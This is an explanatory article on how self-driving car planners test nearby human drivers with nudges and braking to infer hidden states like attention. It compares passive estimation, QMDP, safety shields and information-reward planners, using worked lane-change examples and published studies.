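# How a self-driving car can test a human driver to learn their hidden state, and what the test costs

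## The problem: planning around a driver whose state cannot be seen

A self-driving car that needs to change lanes in dense traffic usually has another driver beside it, and whether it can pull in ahead depends on what that driver does. Some drivers brake and leave a gap. Others hold their speed, perhaps because they are in a hurry or are looking at a phone and have not noticed the self-driving car. Cameras and radar measure the other vehicle's position and speed, but not its driver's attention or willingness to yield. While both vehicles hold their course and speed, an attentive driver and a distracted one can look much the same.

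People often judge another driver's state by drifting slightly towards the lane line and watching how that driver responds. A self-driving car can do this too. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) presents a planner that chooses such movements in order to learn the driver's state. Researchers in robotics and control have since disagreed about when the information is worth the lost time, discomfort and added risk.

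A *hidden state*, written θ, is a property of the driver that affects their actions but that the car cannot observe directly, such as attention, driving style or the goal of leaving at the next exit. The car's *belief* is the probability it currently assigns to each possible hidden state. *Task reward* is the planner's score for the driving itself, based on progress, comfort and distance from other cars. A *probing action* is a movement that the planner chooses at least partly because the driver's reaction will reveal θ.

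Classical planners don't use probing actions because they split the work between two modules. One predicts where the other vehicle will go, and the other plans a path around that prediction as if it were fixed. *When to Probe and When to Act* (Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu, 2026) describes how this fails when the prediction stays ambiguous. The planner has to avoid everything the driver might do, so no acceptable move remains and the car stays still. Roboticists call this the frozen robot problem.

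### Two vehicles as one system

The alternative is to model both vehicles together. Let x stand for the physical situation (the position, speed and heading of each vehicle), a for the car's steering and acceleration, and h for the driver's. The situation one time step later is then

x′ = f(x, a, h).

The driver's action h depends on the car's action a. If the car moves towards the lane line, an attentive driver who would otherwise have held their speed may slow down. The car's movement therefore changes the next situation both directly and through the driver's response.

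The interaction between the car and the driver is strictly a game, since the driver is also anticipating the car. Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* approximates it as a leader–follower game, in which the car chooses a plan and the driver responds as well as they can. This greatly reduces the computation, but it assumes that the modelled driver knows in advance what the car will do over the next few seconds, which no real driver does.

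Adding the hidden state turns the problem into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of sequential decisions in which part of the state is hidden. The full state is the pair (x, θ). The car sees only x and uses the driver's actions as evidence about θ. At each step, it collects task reward r(x, a, h). Sadigh and colleagues assume that θ stays the same throughout the interaction, so a distracted driver stays distracted.

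A solution to the POMDP gives the best action for every combination of physical situation and belief b. The value V of being in such a position satisfies a recursion:

V(x, b) = max over a of E[ r(x, a, h) + V(x′, b′) ],

where E is the average over what the driver might do and b′ is the belief after the car has seen it. Because b′ sits inside the value on the right, the score of an action already includes whatever good the resulting knowledge will do later. Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, point out the consequence. The optimal policy probes the driver exactly as far as probing improves the expected driving, and no further. If engineers could solve the recursion, they would not need a separate theory of probing.

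A planner can solve this problem exactly only in the smallest cases. To score one action, it has to consider each possible reaction, update its belief, find the best next action for that belief, and repeat this to the end of the horizon. With five candidate manoeuvres and three possible reactions per step, ten steps already produce more than 500 billion branches, and real steering, speed and belief are continuous. Hu and Fisac note that dividing the belief into a grid can approximate the average over reactions as closely as one likes, but the computation required grows exponentially. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* proves that planning with partially observed states is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Nobody knows a general method whose running time stays manageable as such problems grow.

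### Dual control

Control engineers faced the same problem decades before self-driving cars. In *Dual control theory. I*, Feldbaum (1960) introduced dual control, in which a controller must use the same actions to steer an uncertain system and learn about it. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) explains that these goals compete, because a controller that focuses too much on one can fail at the other.

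Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, study perhaps the simplest example, a system whose state is a single number and whose gain, the strength of its response to control, is unknown. If the controller plans only one step ahead, its best action shrinks as its uncertainty about the gain grows. But a tiny action provides almost no information about the gain, so the uncertainty persists and the controller keeps doing almost nothing. Control theorists call this the turn-off phenomenon, and it closely resembles the frozen car. Probing appears only when the controller plans at least two steps ahead, because only then can it use what it learns in a later decision. But even with two steps, the expected cost has no closed formula, and Klenske and Hennig have to estimate it by random sampling.

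Probing is not always worthwhile, even in problems as small as this. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, simulated seven versions of a similar two-step problem. In six of them, the need for caution outweighed the benefit of probing, and ordinary control often revealed the gain incidentally. The exception was a version in which the best initial guess of the gain was zero. There, four of the approximate methods they compared applied no control in the first step and had an average cost of 24.10. Bar-Shalom and Tse's own method, which does probe, reduced this to 18.70, compared with 17.60 for the best first action they could find by simulation. A planner near an unknown driver must similarly judge whether that person will reveal enough without being probed.

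### A model of the driver

The planner can learn from a reaction only if it has some idea of how different drivers react. Most of the work in this field relies on the *noisily rational* driver model, which Hu and Fisac trace to cognitive science. Drivers have a reward of their own, and they pick actions with a probability that rises exponentially in that reward:

P(h | x, a, θ) ∝ exp( R(x, a, h; θ) ).

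Here R is the driver's reward, which depends on the hidden state θ. Only differences in reward affect the probabilities. If slowing down gives a driver 2.2 more units of reward than holding speed, slowing down is about nine times as likely, since exp(2.2) is about 9. If both actions give the same reward, they are equally likely. The model therefore allows for mistakes and whims, but mistakes that lose a lot of reward are rare.

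Somebody still has to supply the driver's reward, and few drivers could write theirs down. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers it from recorded driving by searching for a reward that would make that driving likely, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, writes the driver's reward as a weighted sum of hand-written features: distance from the edges of the road, distance from the middle of the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading along the road, and a penalty for closeness to another vehicle, which extends further in front of and behind that vehicle than to its sides. For any choice of weights, the probability of a recorded trajectory is the exponential of its reward divided by the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all the trajectories the driver could have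 taken. The fitting procedure adjusts the weights to make the recorded driving as probable as possible.

The data for this fit came from one human driver, whom Sadigh recorded in a simulator among autonomous cars on routes fixed in advance. She and her colleagues modeled a distracted driver by taking the general driver's weights and lowering the one on collision avoidance by hand, rather than fitting a second reward to distracted people. The modeled driver therefore minds collisions less. That is a reasonable first guess, though a person reading a text message presumably minds collisions as much as anyone and simply does not see them coming. Hu and Fisac treat distraction as a matter of degree, mixing a focused way of driving with a distracted one, and leave the designer to supply the rewards from domain knowledge or earlier data.

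### From a reaction to a belief, and from a belief to a plan

Once the planner has a probability for each reaction under each hidden state, Bayes' rule does the rest. The new belief in θ is proportional to the old belief multiplied by the probability that a driver with that θ would have done what this driver just did:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(h | x, a, θ).

The planner then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The formula includes the car's own action a, so the car's choice of action affects how much it can learn. If attentive and distracted drivers would respond to a in the same way, the observed response is equally probable for both, and the belief does not change. The car learns more from an action when the two kinds of driver would respond to it more differently.

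The usual measure of how uncertain a belief is, is its *entropy*:

H(b) = −Σ b(θ) log₂ b(θ).

With two possible hidden states, entropy is one bit when the belief is split evenly and zero when the car is certain. It falls slowly at first as the car becomes more confident. Entropy is still 0.97 bits when the car assigns a probability of 0.6 to one state, and 0.47 bits when it assigns 0.9.

Most of these systems use *model predictive control* (MPC). The planner works out a short sequence of actions, carries out only the first, observes what happened, updates its belief and plans again. Sadigh's reasons for this choice are that computing a full policy for every future situation is infeasible, and that a car's sensors have a limited range, so a long plan would rest on guesswork. With constant replanning, even a planner that ignores the value of information revises its belief as it goes, but it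 doesn't take those future revisions into account when it chooses its next action.

### A lane change in numbers

The following example illustrates the trade-off with invented numbers and only two decisions, the fewest that allow probing to matter. A self-driving car is trying to change lanes, and the driver alongside is either attentive or distracted, with probability 0.5 each. The car first either nudges towards the other lane or keeps to its own. It then observes whether the driver slows, and merges either ahead of the driver or behind. Nudging lowers the task reward by 0.2 units because it reduces comfort and the distance between the cars, while keeping to the lane leaves the reward unchanged.

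| | Attentive driver | Distracted driver |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of slowing if the car nudges | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Probability of slowing if the car keeps its lane | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Task reward for merging ahead | +10 | −20 |
| Task reward for merging behind | +2 | +2 |

In the noisily rational model, slowing after a nudge is worth about 2.2 units more to the attentive driver than holding speed, and about 1.4 units less to the distracted driver.

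Suppose the car nudges and the driver slows. The probability that the driver is attentive and slows is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the probability that the driver is distracted and slows is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The car's belief that the driver is attentive therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.45 / 0.55, or 0.82. If the driver does not slow, the two probabilities are 0.05 and 0.40, and the belief drops to 0.11. Without a nudge, the same calculation changes the belief much less.

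| Car's action | Driver's reaction | How often this happens | Belief in "attentive" afterwards | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudges | Slows | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Nudges | Does not slow | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Keeps its lane | Slows | 0.125 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Keeps its lane | Does not slow | 0.875 | 0.49 | 1.00 |

The car learns more by nudging because an attentive driver is then four and a half times as likely to slow as a distracted one, compared with one and a half times as likely without a nudge. When the car keeps its lane, it sees no slowing in seven cases out of eight, and its estimate of the driver's state then barely changes.

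The car's belief about the driver matters only if it changes the second decision, whether to merge ahead or behind. If p is the belief in "attentive", merging ahead has an expected reward of 10p − 20(1 − p), or 30p − 20. Merging behind always yields 2, so merging ahead is the better choice only when p is above 22/30, about 0.73. At the initial belief of 0.5, its expected reward is −5. Nothing the car can observe while keeping its lane raises p above the threshold. After a nudge, p passes the threshold only if the driver slows. It then reaches 0.82, so roughly two in eleven of those merges would still cut in front of an inattentive driver.

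Researchers have proposed four ways to plan around a driver's hidden state, which differ mainly in how they treat what the car has yet to learn. In *passive estimation*, the car updates its belief from what the driver does but never chooses a movement in order to learn more. *Explicit dual control*, which includes the 2016 planner of Sadigh and colleagues, adds a separate term for information to the task reward, so the car will give up some progress or comfort to learn about the driver. In *implicit dual control*, the approach of Hu and Fisac, the car plans for task reward alone but predicts how its belief will change along each branch of the future, so it tests the driver only when it expects that doing so will improve its driving. In *risk-limited probing*, a recent version of which comes from Wang and colleagues, the car is rewarded for reducing its uncertainty but must keep a wider safety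 margin while the driver's state remains ambiguous.

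## The case for passive estimation with a safety backup

Other drivers reveal information even when no one tests them. They speed up to close a gap, ease off when a turn signal comes on, or wander in their lane while reading a message. A car that estimates passively can update its belief from this evidence with very little computation, and it never crowds or startles anyone just to find out what they will do.

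The fullest defence of this approach comes from research on shared autonomy, in which a robot has to infer a person's goal while helping them reach it. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) argues that the person's ordinary inputs already provide information about the goal, and that repeated queries from the robot would probably frustrate them. In *Acting under Uncertainty for Information Gathering and Shared Autonomy*, Javdani (2017) tested the idea with people who steered a robot arm towards a bite of food. The comparison method gave no help until it could predict with confidence which bite the person wanted. That took 29.4 seconds on average, and the method helped for only 31% of the time. Javdani's planner helped from the start, because turning the fork the right way and moving closer were useful for every bite on the plate. With this planner,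 people reached their goals faster and used the joystick less.

A car can sometimes do the same. Leaving a slightly larger gap makes sense whether the driver beside it is attentive or distracted, so the car doesn't need to know which. But a person at a joystick keeps revealing their goal by pushing towards it, while a driver who holds a steady speed in the next lane may reveal very little for a long time.

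### How QMDP chooses an action

Javdani's planner uses an approximation called QMDP, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995) introduced in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. Q is the usual symbol for the value of an action, and an MDP is a Markov decision process in which nothing is hidden. The planner first solves the driving problem separately for each hidden state, as though it knew that state. This gives every action a score Q(x, a; θ), made up of the immediate reward and the best that can follow. The planner then averages the scores using its current belief and takes the action with the highest average:

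a* = argmax over a of Σ b(θ) Q(x, a; θ).

This takes far less computation than solving the full POMDP, because the planner never has to calculate how its belief might change. Javdani's system ran at 50 updates a second.

Javdani also calls the method hindsight optimization. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (Arora, Choudhury and Scherer, 2018) uses that name only for a closely related method that treats the uncertainty as permanent, whereas QMDP assumes it will disappear after the next action.

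In the lane-change example, the other driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted. A car that knew which would merge ahead of an attentive driver for a reward of 10, or behind a distracted one for a reward of 2. QMDP assumes that the car will know the driver's state at the second decision, so it scores keeping the lane at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. It makes the same assumption about nudging, but nudging reduces the reward by 0.2, so it scores 5.8. The car therefore keeps its lane, where nothing it observes makes merging ahead worthwhile, and then merges behind for a reward of 2.

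QMDP's estimate is 4 units too high because it picks the best merge for each kind of driver before averaging, which gives 6. The real car has to pick one merge without knowing which driver it faces. Its two options average −5 and 2, so the best it can expect is 2. The average of the best outcomes can never be lower than the best average, which is why *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) describes the QMDP value as an upper bound on the true value.

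The same assumption removes any reason to probe, because the car would know the driver's state at the next step whatever it did. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) calls the assumption "strong, crude" for this reason. Arora and colleagues define an informative action as one that yields an observation but that a planner with full knowledge would never choose. They prove that QMDP does worse than the best policy whenever the information from such an action gains more reward than the action loses. The nudge fits their definition, since a car that already knew the driver's state would have no reason to nudge.

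An agent using QMDP can still gather information by accident. Arora and colleagues use a standard puzzle in which an agent faces two doors, one with a reward of 100 behind it and the other with a tiger. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and reveals where the tiger is. They conclude that a QMDP agent never listens, but this depends on the rules. If opening a door ends the game, their formula gives listening a value of 99 and each door a value of 50. The agent then listens because QMDP assumes it will know where the tiger is after its next action, and listening is the way to wait with the smallest penalty. In traffic, that action is usually staying in the lane.

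QMDP does account for uncertainty at the moment of decision. *Timely Monitoring of Dynamic Sources with Observations from Multiple Wireless Sensors* (2020) contrasts it with a simpler policy that acts on the most likely state and ignores the rest of the belief. Suppose the driver slows while the car keeps its lane, and the belief that the driver is attentive rises to 0.60. The simpler policy would merge ahead, for an expected reward of −2, while QMDP would merge behind, for a reward of 2.

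How much a passive car loses depends on how much ordinary driving reveals about the driver. Suppose the car signals, as it would for any lane change, and an attentive driver then slows with probability 0.6 and a distracted one with probability 0.1. If the driver slows, the car's belief that the driver is attentive rises to 0.86 and it merges ahead. Its average reward is 3.3 instead of 2, and it gets this without nudging anyone. The case for passive estimation is strongest if most traffic resembles this version of the example more than the original.

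### The shield

A passive planner can also misjudge a driver and merge when it shouldn't. Engineers guard against this with a *shield*, a separate controller that overrides the plan when a dangerous state is near. *SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) defines the shield using two sets of situations. The failure set contains every situation the car must avoid. In the paper's highway example, the car must not leave the road or be within both 5.5 metres lengthwise and 2 metres sideways of the other vehicle. The safe set contains the situations from which a fallback manoeuvre can keep the car out of the failure set indefinitely, whatever the other driver does within assumed physical limits.

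At each step, the shield checks the action the planner proposes. If any possible action by the driver could then take the two vehicles out of the safe set, the fallback takes over. Otherwise the planner keeps control. The safety guarantee depends on the limits assumed for the driver's braking and steering, and on accurate measurements of both vehicles. It still holds when the car has mistaken a distracted driver for an attentive one, because it doesn't depend on the car's belief about the driver.

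The fallback is typically an aggressive emergency manoeuvre, so a car that often relies on it will be slow and uncomfortable. This tends to happen when the planner doesn't account for the shield. It plans an efficient path, the shield blocks part of it, and the car ends up on an inefficient path that the planner never evaluated.

### Planning around the shield

Shielding-Aware Robust Planning (SHARP) accounts for the shield when it plans. Whenever an action in a simulated future would trigger an override, the planner substitutes the emergency manoeuvre and adds the penalty for it. Even a small chance that the driver will change lanes may then justify staying back for a few seconds.

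The planner infers the driver's intent passively. In the highway test, the hidden state is the driver's preferred lane, and the planner also estimates how closely the driver follows the noisily rational model. When the driver does something unlikely under that model, the planner lowers this second estimate and predicts a wider range of behavior.

Hu and colleagues built two versions. The first applies QMDP, using a table of values computed in advance. The second builds a tree of up to 70 future situations, simulates different driver actions along the branches, and updates the belief on each branch as if the car had seen those actions. It uses the QMDP values to score what happens after the tree ends. Solving the resulting problem takes about 60 milliseconds.

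The tree version therefore anticipates what it will learn and can wait for evidence, but it still has no reason to probe the driver. To keep the computation fast, Hu and colleagues assume that the driver does not react to the car, so nothing the car does in the simulation can change what the driver reveals.

They tested both versions against recorded human trajectories from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. In 50 runs the car had to overtake on a highway, and in another 50 it met a driver at an intersection who might stop, go straight or turn right. The main comparison planner had the same shield and inference method, but it avoided collisions through a penalty for getting close to other cars and did not anticipate the shield's overrides. SHARP performed at least 16% better than this planner on average, measured by a cost function that the designers set for the whole drive.

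In one highway run, the tree version predicted that the driver would move right, followed in the left lane without triggering the shield, and overtook when a gap opened. The QMDP version also triggered few overrides but drove more conservatively, which Hu and colleagues attribute to its overly optimistic assumption about uncertainty. Every planner in the comparison was passive, so the 16% measures the benefit of anticipating the shield. The comparison did not test whether a car that probed would have done even better.

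Replayed trajectories couldn't settle that question, because a recorded driver follows the same path whatever the simulated car does. If the car nudges towards the lane line, even an attentive driver in the recording doesn't react, so a planner designed to expect a reaction would wrongly classify that driver as distracted. Replay therefore makes probing look useless. It also hides any harm from probing, because recorded drivers can't brake in alarm at what the simulated car does. SHARP's assumption that drivers don't react is exactly true in such a test.

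Hu and colleagues partly address this with 50 more highway runs against a simulated driver who does respond. This driver follows a standard car-following model with a one-second reaction time and changes lanes at random. SHARP still outperformed the comparison planner. But the simulated driver's settings were fixed, so there was no varying attention or willingness to yield for the car to discover. Hu and colleagues say that neglecting human reactions can limit SHARP's performance.

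### The frozen robot

The main objection to passive planning is that the car may wait indefinitely, which is known as the frozen robot problem. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes how this happens to a robot that predicts each person's path separately. The further ahead the robot predicts, the larger the area each person might occupy. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this an "uncertainty explosion". Together, the areas block every path, so the robot stops or takes an evasive route that may be more dangerous than stopping.

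A passive car can get stuck in much the same way if the driver beside it reveals nothing while it waits. Sadigh and colleagues simulated an intersection scenario in which the passive car stayed still and learned little about the driver. But that car was rewarded only for avoiding collisions, so it gained nothing by going. A passive planner that was also rewarded for progress might have moved.

QMDP can also cause delay. Suppose the car in the lane-change example can put off the merge any number of times, with a penalty of 0.2 each time. If p is its belief in "attentive", QMDP scores waiting at 2 + 8p − 0.2, merging ahead at 30p − 20 and merging behind at 2. Waiting scores highest while p is between 0.025 and 0.99. With the original probabilities of slowing, and independent evidence at each step, p would take several hundred steps on average to leave that range beside an attentive driver.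 The shield doesn't end the delay, because waiting is safe.

Much of the freezing, though, comes from how the planner models other people, and changing that model can fix it without probing anyone. Trautman argues that better predictions of individuals are not enough, because even with perfect predictions of where each person would walk if the robot weren't there, a row of people walking shoulder to shoulder would leave it no gap. People get through crowds because others make room for them. His planner therefore predicts the robot's path and the pedestrians' paths jointly, so that each path bends around the others.

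He tested it in a busy cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. A planner that predicted each person's movement separately was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs, while the cooperative model was unsafe in 19% of 108. Trautman followed the robot and counted a run as unsafe if he stopped it because a collision seemed imminent, so the result depends partly on the judgement of the planner's designer. Both planners failed consistently once the crowd exceeded 0.8 people per square metre. *Frozone* (2020) also notes that robots in sufficiently dense crowds can hardly avoid freezing altogether unless people cooperate.

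These figures come from pedestrians and a robot that moved at no more than 0.3 metres per second, so they don't carry over to a highway, though the mechanism plausibly does. A car that expects drivers to respond can start towards a gap that a non-reactive model would treat as closed, and it may learn about the driver as it moves. If a nudge in the lane-change example gained 0.1 units of progress instead of losing 0.2, QMDP would score it at 6.1 against 6 for keeping the lane. The car would nudge to make progress, then update its belief from the driver's reaction. A reactive model helps less when every informative movement carries a penalty and the safety of the merge depends on whether this particular driver is paying attention.

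## Adding a reward for information

QMDP gives the car no reason to nudge, because it assumes that the driver's state is about to become known. Sadigh and colleagues' planner provides a reason by adding the expected fall in entropy to the task reward, so a movement that reveals something about the driver scores higher than an equally smooth one that reveals nothing. Sadigh later placed the method within a wider account of how cars and drivers influence each other. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) also analyzes how active estimation affects the car's own task reward.

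### Scoring a candidate plan

The planner starts with a candidate plan a, which is now a whole sequence of steering and acceleration commands. For each hidden state θ, it predicts how a driver in that state would respond. It takes the response that earns the driver the most reward over the sequence:

h*(a; θ) = argmax over h of R(x, a, h; θ).

Next, it works out what the car would believe after seeing that response, using the noisily rational model and Bayes' rule. With two hidden states, there are two predicted responses and therefore two predicted beliefs. Let b_θ be the belief that would follow the response of a driver in state θ. The score of the plan is an average over the current belief b:

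J(a) = Σ b(θ) [ r(x, a, h*(a; θ)) + λ ( H(b) − H(b_θ) ) ].

Here r is the task reward for the whole sequence, and λ is the *information weight*, the amount of task reward the planner will give up for one bit of information. The planner adjusts a to raise this score and replans after every command.

Sadigh and colleagues define the information reward at each step as the fall in entropy from that step to the next. When these rewards are added up over the sequence, the intermediate entropies cancel, leaving only the starting entropy minus the final entropy. The sum is therefore the same whether the car learns about the driver in the first half-second or the last, although a gap in traffic may close in the meantime.

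λ multiplies the information term in the thesis, as in the formula above, but the task reward in the 2016 paper. A large λ therefore makes the car probe often in the thesis and rarely in the 2016 paper.

### Improving the plan

Steering and acceleration are continuous, so the planner can't list every plan and pick the best. Instead, it has to adjust a plan in the direction that improves the score. To find that direction, it needs the gradient, the derivative of the score with respect to every command in the plan.

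A change in the plan affects the score directly and also through the driver's response. If J_θ is the part of the score that belongs to hidden state θ, the chain rule gives

dJ_θ/da = ∂J_θ/∂a + (∂J_θ/∂h)(dh*/da).

Standard software can compute the two partial derivatives of J_θ. The difficult factor is dh*/da, which describes how the driver's best response changes with the car's plan. No formula exists for h* itself, because it is the result of an optimization. The planner could change each command slightly and solve the driver's problem again each time, but that would be slow.

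Sadigh and colleagues instead use a property that every best response has. At the driver's optimum, no small change in the driver's actions can raise their reward, so the first derivative is zero:

∂R/∂h = 0 at h = h*(a; θ).

This is true for every plan a. If the plan changes a little, the driver's response must change by just enough to keep the derivative at zero. Differentiating both sides with respect to a therefore gives

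(∂²R/∂h²)(dh*/da) + ∂²R/∂h∂a = 0,

and solving for the unknown factor gives

dh*/da = −(∂²R/∂h²)⁻¹ (∂²R/∂h∂a).

Both second derivatives come from the driver's reward function, which the planner already has. They are matrices, so the order of multiplication matters. The order is correct in the thesis but reversed in the 2016 paper.

An invented example with single numbers shows what the formula measures. Let a be how far the car moves into the driver's lane, and h how much the driver slows. Suppose the driver's reward is

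R = −½kh² − ½c(a − h)².

The first term represents the driver's dislike of slowing down, and the second their dislike of slowing too little for the space the car has taken. The weight c represents collision avoidance. The second derivatives are −(k + c) and c, so dh*/da = c/(k + c). With k = 1, a driver with c = 4 slows by 0.8 units for every unit the car moves over, while a driver with c = 0.25 slows by 0.2.

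The 2016 planner also distinguishes attentive drivers from distracted ones this way, since its two driver models differ only in the weight on collision avoidance. If the car doesn't move over, both drivers in the example behave identically. The further it moves, the more their responses differ and the more the car learns. The information term therefore favors larger nudges, up to the point where moving any closer to the other vehicle would reduce the task reward by as much as it increases the information term.

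The derivation assumes that the driver's reward is smooth and that nothing limits their response. If a driver is already braking as hard as the car allows, a further nudge can't make them brake harder, but the formula would still predict that it does.

Sadigh and colleagues used the gradient in L-BFGS, a standard method that estimates the curvature of the score from recent gradients, which lets it take better steps than a method that simply goes uphill. It finds the best plan near its starting point, so a search that starts from a nudge may miss a better plan that involves dropping back. Sadigh and colleagues describe the computation as close to real time but say it still needs to be faster.

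### Choosing the information weight

In the lane-change example, the car starts with one bit of uncertainty. A nudge reduces this to an expected 0.55 × 0.68 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.60 bits, where each term is the probability of a reaction times the entropy that remains after it. The expected information gain is therefore 0.40 bits, compared with 0.004 bits for keeping the lane.

The nudge loses 0.2 units of task reward, so a planner that looks no further than this first decision nudges when

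0.40λ − 0.2 > 0.004λ,

which means when λ is above about 0.51 units of task reward per bit. Below that value, the car keeps its lane and, as with QMDP, ends up merging behind.

The incentive to nudge weakens as the car becomes more certain. Suppose λ is 1 and the car has nudged once. If the driver slowed, the car's belief that the driver is attentive is 0.82, and a second nudge would bring another 0.26 bits on average, which still outweighs the loss of 0.2. If the driver did not slow, the belief is 0.11 and a second nudge would bring only 0.16 bits, so the car stops nudging without a separate stopping rule. The incentive also fades in Wang and colleagues' 2026 planner, which penalizes a lack of "clarity", a measure that approaches one as the estimate becomes precise.

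The theory does not determine the value of λ. Sadigh and colleagues chose it by experiment, and point to existing techniques that could adapt it over time. They kept the task reward in the score at least for safety, so that the car would keep avoiding collisions while it probed. Even so, Sadigh reports that the car sometimes came dangerously close to the other vehicle.

A single λ also has to work in very different situations. A value that produces a gentle nudge on an open highway could produce no probing at an intersection where every probe loses twice as much task reward, because the threshold there would be about 1.02. Sadigh and colleagues claim only that their method estimates the driver's state better than a passive one does, not that it solves the underlying POMDP better. They list the balance between learning and driving as an open problem.

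### One predicted reaction for each kind of driver

The 0.40 bits in the example come from averaging over everything the driver might do. The 2016 planner instead predicts one reaction for each hidden state, the driver's best response, and evaluates its belief only for those reactions. But when it updates its belief from a real driver's actions, it uses the noisily rational model, in which drivers often don't choose the best response.

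This shortcut makes the gradient calculation possible, and it changes the result only slightly in the original example. An attentive driver's most likely reaction to a nudge is to slow, and a distracted driver's is to carry on. Giving each of these reactions a weight of 0.5 produces a gain of 0.41 bits instead of 0.40.

The shortcut does much worse when both kinds of driver have the same most likely reaction. Suppose a gentler nudge makes an attentive driver slow with probability 0.45 and a distracted one with probability 0.05. Both will most likely carry on, so the planner doesn't account for the information it would get if the driver slowed. If the belief is evenly split, the driver slows a quarter of the time, which would raise the belief in "attentive" to 0.9.

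| Car's action | Belief in "attentive" beforehand | Information gain, averaged over all reactions (bits) | Information gain, at best responses only (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original nudge | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Keeps its lane | 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Gentler nudge | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Gentler nudge | 0.9 | 0.05 | −0.17 |

The last row has the wrong sign. When the car already puts the probability that the driver is attentive at 90%, seeing them carry on would make that estimate less certain. The shortcut includes only this outcome, so the planner would score the gentler nudge as losing information. The expected gain over all reactions can never be negative, because the outcomes that increase certainty at least make up for those that reduce it. A planner that uses best responses may therefore choose a dramatic probe, which makes the two kinds of driver react visibly differently, over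 a mild one that would have revealed nearly as much.

The shortcut also affects the task reward, where the consequences are more serious. In the example, one attentive driver in ten doesn't slow after a nudge. The planner accounts for this when it updates its belief, but it predicts the task reward as if every attentive driver slows. The score therefore omits the collision penalty for the driver who doesn't, even though the penalty is meant to guard against such rare reactions.

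A planner can avoid these errors by averaging over the driver's possible reactions, but this takes more computation. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) defines its information term this way, as the expected entropy over the possible observations that follow an action. The term covers both the driver's intent, such as whether to yield, and the ways they might carry out each intent. The formula adds up the uncertainty within every intent without weighting it by that intent's probability. The car could therefore earn a reward for learning how the driver would refuse to yield, even when it is almost certain that they will yield.

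### What the simulated car did

Sadigh and colleagues tested their planner in a simple driving simulator that treated each vehicle as a point with a position, heading and speed. In all three scenarios, the simulated driver was either attentive or distracted, and the comparison car estimated which by passive observation. The optimization produced the probing movements described below without anyone programming them.

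In the first scenario, the two vehicles travelled in neighbouring highway lanes, and the car nudged into the driver's lane. A distracted driver kept their speed and got closer. An attentive driver would slow down if timid and speed up if aggressive. Both reactions reveal attention, but only slowing down helps a car that wants to merge ahead. A planner that tests only for attention could therefore learn whether the driver is attentive and still not know whether they will yield.

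In the second scenario, the car was ahead of the driver in the same lane. It braked to see whether the driver would brake too. An attentive driver kept a safe distance, while a distracted one closed in. In the third scenario, the car inched forward at an intersection, and an attentive driver slowed to stay clear of it.

The active car reached a more accurate belief than the passive one in every scenario. The passive car sometimes mistook attentive drivers for distracted ones, or the reverse. Attentive and distracted drivers followed much more similar paths when the car didn't probe them. The difference between them was especially visible when the car braked ahead of them or inched into the intersection.

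These results show that the optimization works when its assumptions are true. Each simulated driver maximized the same reward function that the planner used to predict them, so they could not react in ways that its model didn't allow for, as a real driver might. Sadigh and colleagues also ran the scenarios with eight people at a driving simulator, and probing again gave better estimates.

The thesis adds a test where the hidden state is instead whether the driver beside the car wants to merge into its lane. Each candidate reward function for the driver puts weight on only one possible goal. The passive car stayed alongside and got ambiguous evidence, because a driver who wants to merge but has no room can only speed up, slow down or drift a little. When the active car slowed and moved away within its lane, a driver who wanted to merge started to move over, so the car could tell what the driver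 wanted.

The driver completed the merge sooner than with the passive car, even though the planner had no reward for helping. The probe was courteous in this case, and nothing in the formula makes probes aggressive. The car's behavior depends on which movement would distinguish the hypotheses with the least loss of task reward.

All of these tests treat the hidden state as fixed. Sadigh and colleagues note that a test might change it, for instance by making a defensive driver more aggressive when the car nudges towards them. The car would then be measuring a state it had partly caused.

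### Rewarding a change of belief

Later researchers kept the idea of a bonus but changed what it measures. Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, reward the car for choosing actions that would most challenge its current belief. They measure the change from the old belief b to the predicted belief b′ with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. If m is the average of the two beliefs, this is

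D(b, b′) = ½ Σ b(θ) log₂( b(θ)/m(θ) ) + ½ Σ b′(θ) log₂( b′(θ)/m(θ) ).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the car's beliefs before and after a test is zero when the beliefs are identical and one bit when they don't overlap. It differs most clearly from the change in entropy when the car starts out confident and wrong. Suppose the probability it gives to the driver being attentive falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The entropy is 0.47 bits both before and after, so a planner that rewards a fall in entropy gives no reward for this change, even though the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.53 bits.

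The choice matters less if a planner averages over all possible reactions, because the expected fall in entropy then equals the expected value of a closely related measure of how far the belief moves. But Wang, Lyu and Dolan also predict only the best response for each hidden state, so the difference can be substantial for their planner.

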